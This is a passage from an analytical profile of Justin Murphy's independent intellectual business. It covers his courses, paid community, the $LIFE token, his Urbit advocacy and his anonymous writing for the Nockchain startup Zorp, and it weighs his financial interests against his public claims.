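AI came up again in April 2026, when Murphy interviewed Siegel about *The Information State*, but the views in Murphy's summary of the episode are mostly Siegel's. Siegel argues that the United States now governs through digital systems instead of law and traditional institutions. He had used software from the data company Palantir as an army intelligence officer in Afghanistan, and he describes a "paradox of information" in which such systems look all-powerful but routinely fail to produce the political results their users want.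 He expects AI both to concentrate power on a planetary scale and to influence people in more intimate ways.

Siegel's paradox supports Murphy's view that politics struggles to control complex systems. The rest of Siegel's thesis fits less well with Murphy's reading of "Meltdown", in which politics defends itself against an intelligence from outside, because Siegel argues that the state has already adopted the technology as a means of governing. The two men also discussed the standoff between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Murphy's reading would instead lead one to expect the government to defend restrictions on AI and the company to oppose them.

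## How the independent work is organised and paid for

Murphy's company has earned money from subscriptions, courses, a private community and a printed periodical. He also offered paid calls about building an audience and making money from intellectual work (*Justin Murphy on Superpeer*). Nearly all the figures for the business come from him.

### From free newsletter to paid course

Most customers probably began as readers of the free weekly newsletter. Murphy said it had about 5,000 readers in December 2020 and 6,000 the following March, according to the episode catalogue *Explore every episode of the podcast Other Life*. His audience kept growing for some time, so the list was probably longer by 2023, when he says growth stalled.

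Patreon was an early source of income for the podcast. In October 2020 Murphy thanked his supporters for helping him "keep the lights on". He promised new patrons "some cool stuff", but the episode notes don't list the rewards or prices. He was still advertising Patreon in March 2021, but by 2023 he was sending listeners to his own membership scheme instead.

The eight-week courses are the clearest example of how Murphy used free material to sell paid work. He interviewed a teacher on the podcast, offered listeners a free reading list, and then invited them to enrol. For the course on Carl Jung, he released a "warm-up" conversation with the cultural critic John David Ebert on 18 January 2021 and another on 11 February. A question session followed that Saturday, and teaching began on 20 February. He used the same approach to promote a course on Leo Strauss with Michael Millerman and one on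 Deleuze and Heidegger with Johannes Niederhauser. Murphy's role was close to a publisher's, since he supplied the audience and the guest supplied much of the expertise. It's unclear what students paid or how he and the teachers divided the money.

By spring 2023 Murphy was arguing on Other Life that cheap machine-written content would make deep classical education and a distinctive artistic personality more valuable. He may be right, but he also has a financial interest in this forecast because he sells courses on philosophers.

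### IndieThinkers.org and the arithmetic of a salary

IndieThinkers.org is Murphy's paid community for people doing intellectual work outside institutions. In 2020 and 2021 he asked people to request an invitation, and later he sold places in cohorts. The sales page listed a four-week course at $600, with a 30-day money-back guarantee. Buyers got immediate access to the private community, two group conferences, four lectures, four question sessions and sixteen optional co-working sessions, where members work on their own projects alongside each other. The cohort ran from 11 September to 9 October and sold out, but the page doesn't give the year or the number of places.

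The community and the podcast supported each other. Murphy met the comics publisher Tom Kaczynski through IndieThinkers and then interviewed him for the podcast. Nina Power, twice a podcast guest, wrote one of the course's testimonials.

If a British lecturer earns £45,000, or about $60,000 at $1.33 to the pound, Murphy would have to sell 100 places a year at $600 each to replace his old salary. That is 1.7% of the 6,000 newsletter readers he had in 2021. It looks manageable for one year, but few people would take the same introductory course twice, so he would need about 100 new customers every year. A membership renews, but it usually costs less. At an assumed $10 a month, he would need 500 members, or 8.3% of those readers. These figures leave out refunds, payment fees, business costs and the pension contributions that a university makes.

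The total Murphy reports is consistent with a modest living. In May 2025 he said on Other Life that he had earned "a few" hundred thousand dollars from books, courses, subscriptions and other experiments since leaving academia. If he meant $300,000, that is between $50,000 and $60,000 a year, depending on whether one counts five years, as he did, or nearly six. He didn't say whether the figure was before or after costs, and he gave it in an advertisement for his book about working independently.

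### Membership and the print edition

By October 2022 the company sold several levels of membership. Simpson (2022), in *Urbit + Creator DAOs with Justin Murphy*, described members-only channels and courses, with no advertising or sponsored content. In early 2023 Murphy also gave away personal servers on Urbit and invited listeners to join a community, telling them "We're building a new country". He was offering customers the accelerationists' idea of exit. By May he was calling it the Other Life community, and joining was free.

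In mid-2023, paying members received a print edition twice a year. By May 2025 Murphy was advertising a monthly one, though he later said that he published only a "handful" of newsletters a year in this period. The print edition may have carried other writing, or it may not have appeared every month.

### The $LIFE token

Murphy also tried to fund the community with its own cryptocurrency. Early in December 2020 he said he was still researching social tokens and wanted a clear model before issuing one. Eleven days later he was answering listeners' questions about why he was launching one. By February 2021 he had a "tokenized" server on Discord, a group-chat service. Software on such servers typically admits only people whose digital wallets hold enough of a token.

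The token was called $LIFE. In the notes to an episode with Jess Sloss, whose company Seed Club helps communities issue tokens, Other Life offered some $LIFE to anyone who joined Murphy's free Urbit group. The notes also mention a $LIFE DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group whose members usually make decisions by voting with tokens.

Giving tokens away attracts members but brings in no money. The tokens gain value if people later need them to get in, and an issuer who has kept some then profits. Murphy had an obvious interest in that outcome, and he had spoken of "real upside". But in October 2022 Simpson still described replacing ordinary memberships with tokens as Murphy's next step, and in 2023 Murphy was asking members for dues. The token therefore seems never to have become the main way members paid.

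### Promoting Urbit

Murphy's larger bet was on Urbit, which Yarvin conceived about two decades ago. According to Compact's *The Rise and Fall of Urbit*, its stated goal is to rebuild networked computing from first principles. Each user runs a personal server and owns a permanent identity, recorded on the Ethereum blockchain. The identities are ranked, with "galaxies" issuing "stars" and stars issuing "planets", which are meant for individual people. Each star can issue about 65,000 planets, so its price depends on how many people investors expect to join.

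Murphy argued that creators should build on Urbit because no company could suspend them there or change the tools without notice. He told Simpson he was tired of moving his audience from one fashionable app to the next, and said Urbit would be "the nuclear bunker of the internet". He also hoped members could vote on which articles to publish and whom to expel, a job he disliked. Simpson's article appeared on Urbit's blog, so it promoted both Murphy and Urbit.

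In May 2025 Murphy explained on Other Life what had gone wrong with Urbit. He had found it soon after a major upgrade let anyone build an app and distribute it across the network. He expected users to attract startups, startups to attract investment, and the resulting apps to attract more users. Three or four startups did raise money, including Uqbar, Holium and Tirrel. By his account, each concluded that it couldn't build what it wanted on Urbit, and left. Some found the network too slow. Automatic updates also kept breaking applications, and Murphy lost whole days, sometimes weeks, to technical problems in his own group.

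Murphy recalled that the price of an Urbit star fell from more than $20,000 to about $1,000. He concluded that he had been right about the project and wrong only about the timeline. He blamed this mistake on the crypto boom, his first experience of owning assets that were rising quickly, and suggested that Urbit might need another twenty years, as Linux had.

This is too lenient. He said his thesis was that Urbit could take off "right now", so the timing was most of his claim. He had also called Urbit underpriced before its price fell by about 95%. In the same episode he suggested that it might again be the most undervalued crypto project, but he gave no deadline, which makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

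Murphy had a financial interest in Urbit. He bought a few stars, received others as gifts for his contributions, and did paid consulting for Urbit startups for a few months. He stressed that Urbit itself never paid him, that he had sold very few stars, and that he held a tiny number compared with investors. But even five stars would have been worth $100,000 at the peak, more than a year of a lecturer's salary, and $5,000 by May 2025. Keeping his stars shows that he believed what he said about Urbit, but it also meant he stood to gain if others were persuaded.

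Yarvin (2019), in *A Founder's Farewell*, gave up his authority over Urbit after 17 years, although his family kept a few thousand stars. Murphy said investors had brought Yarvin back as leader within the year before the May 2025 episode, and thought this gave Urbit a chance to start again.

### Zorp and zero-knowledge proofs

By then Murphy was working for Zorp, a startup that came out of the Urbit community. Logan Allen, a co-founder of Tirrel, had decided that Nock, Urbit's lowest-level programming language, was unusually well suited to zero-knowledge proofs. Zorp was building a new blockchain, Nockchain, around that idea.

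A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a color-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and you want to prove that the colors differ without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

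Computers apply the same principle to calculations. Murphy's example was proving that you have a certain amount of money in the bank without showing the balance. The bank, or someone else trustworthy, would still have to vouch for the balance, because the proof doesn't show that the number fed into it is true.

Murphy also valued these proofs because a very small one can verify a huge amount of data. He called this compression, but nobody can recover the data from the proof. He overstated their power when he said that a proof could show that a program does exactly what it is supposed to do. A proof normally shows that a given program ran correctly and produced a given result, which can be true even if the program has a bug.

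In Bitcoin, computers called miners use a lot of electricity competing to solve puzzles that earn them new coins. Nockchain would make zero-knowledge proofs part of that work. Murphy hoped that miners competing for coins would develop faster hardware for making proofs, which other software could then use. This would work only if the miners' improvements also helped produce the proofs that paying customers want.

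Murphy described the launch as fair because Zorp would reserve no coins in advance and anyone with a Mac mini could mine from the first day. Everyone would have "an equal shot", he said. But people with more computing power would have better odds, as in Bitcoin. He admitted he wasn't close enough to the engineering to understand the details.

His job was to build an audience. Zorp published more than 50 weekly posts that he said he wrote, including 30 or 40 original essays on philosophy, history and anthropology, all without his name. He explained the anonymity by saying Urbit had taught him to work quietly on a project for a long time before promoting it. This protected his reputation if Nockchain failed, but readers of the essays couldn't take his interests into account. He disclosed the work in the podcast episode, but not whether Zorp paid him in money, shares or both. In the same episode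 he complained that people in technology are always "talking their book", meaning praising what they own, and warned writers how easy it is to become a hired "hype man".

### The company's troubles

On 30 November 2023 Murphy released an episode called "we almost just died (and it was great, I think?)" about the company's previous few months. In February 2024 he announced that he had fixed the problems. The notes on Other Life promise lessons about entrepreneurship and pursuing unusual goals but include no figures for debts, sales or members, so the size of the crisis and recovery is unknown.

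Murphy's work for the startup Zorp may have helped support him while he rebuilt a business meant to show that scholars could live from their own audience. He has not said so. In a May 2025 episode, he said he had given the project time for a year and a half, which would put the start around the time of the crisis, but elsewhere in the episode he said Allen had approached him a little over a year before.

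He did not return to his earlier pace after the recovery. The episode list for Other Life shows nothing between March and November 2024, although a gap in the numbering suggests that he later removed two episodes. In Other Life's *I fell off (it's so over)*, from September 2025, he said that his publishing had been sporadic for about two years and that growth had stalled on every platform. Before that, he said, he had considered becoming a big YouTuber, an essayist or a full-time businessman, and every approach had been "moderately successful", but none had "clicked". In late 2020 he had also collected sign-ups for a possible arranged-marriage agency. When he published again, he found that the same number of people still read and watched, which suggests that his audience was loyal.

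### *The Independent Scholar*

Murphy's book *The Independent Scholar* is probably out, but the evidence is thin. In May 2025 he said he had finished writing it and told listeners to order it. In September he was still finishing it, and he apologized to people who had ordered in advance, because he had more than once said printing was imminent and then added new ideas. He wrote "pre-order" in his notes that month and "order" by 16 January 2026. The change suggests that the book came out in between, though he had also used "order" in May, when it wasn't ready.

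His description of it also changed. In May it was a short practical guide to the "ideal model" for earning a living, the one most people could reproduce. In September he put more weight on the lives of earlier independent thinkers, including Baruch Spinoza and Ralph Waldo Emerson, and discussed a chapter on Michel de Montaigne. He argued that the best of them were obsessed with peculiar ideas that few people understood at first, arranged their lives around those ideas, and paid for the work in whatever way suited their circumstances. On this view, a scholar who makes fame or wealth a condition of success will choose the wrong work.

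The lives he chose support the point about circumstances, but they make it harder to believe in a reproducible model. None of the three men lived on subscriptions from a large audience. Montaigne inherited an estate, Spinoza ground lenses and accepted money from friends, and Emerson had an inheritance from his first wife and earned fees on a busy lecture circuit.

### Prestige defection

On The Vance Crowe Podcast, Murphy discussed his move to online teaching as an example of prestige defection. The argument for such defection is that the internet lets a scholar reach students directly, so a university's name matters less than it used to.

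Murphy's career shows that independent work can succeed for one person. He has stayed independent for more than six years, kept an audience and sold out at least one course. He is a less clear example of defection from the university, because he left with a disciplinary charge pending. He also continued to use academic credentials to promote independent work. He called himself a "Full Stack Professor" on Superpeer and listed his journal articles there, and he advertised Millerman's course by mentioning a doctorate from the University of Toronto. If customers choose independent teachers partly for such credentials, the market for their teaching still depends on universities.

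Murphy has also found new patrons in the technology industry. He said in May 2025 that the industry was becoming a patron of arts and letters, and that many scholars would eventually find better homes there than in universities. He added that nobody had yet worked out how to do this, although in the same episode he advertised a book as containing the ideal model. One of his guests that spring, the philosophy lecturer Johnathan Bi, had backing from technology leaders. Bi had given up equity in a startup to lecture, so he is a better example of the new patronage than of academics leaving their posts.
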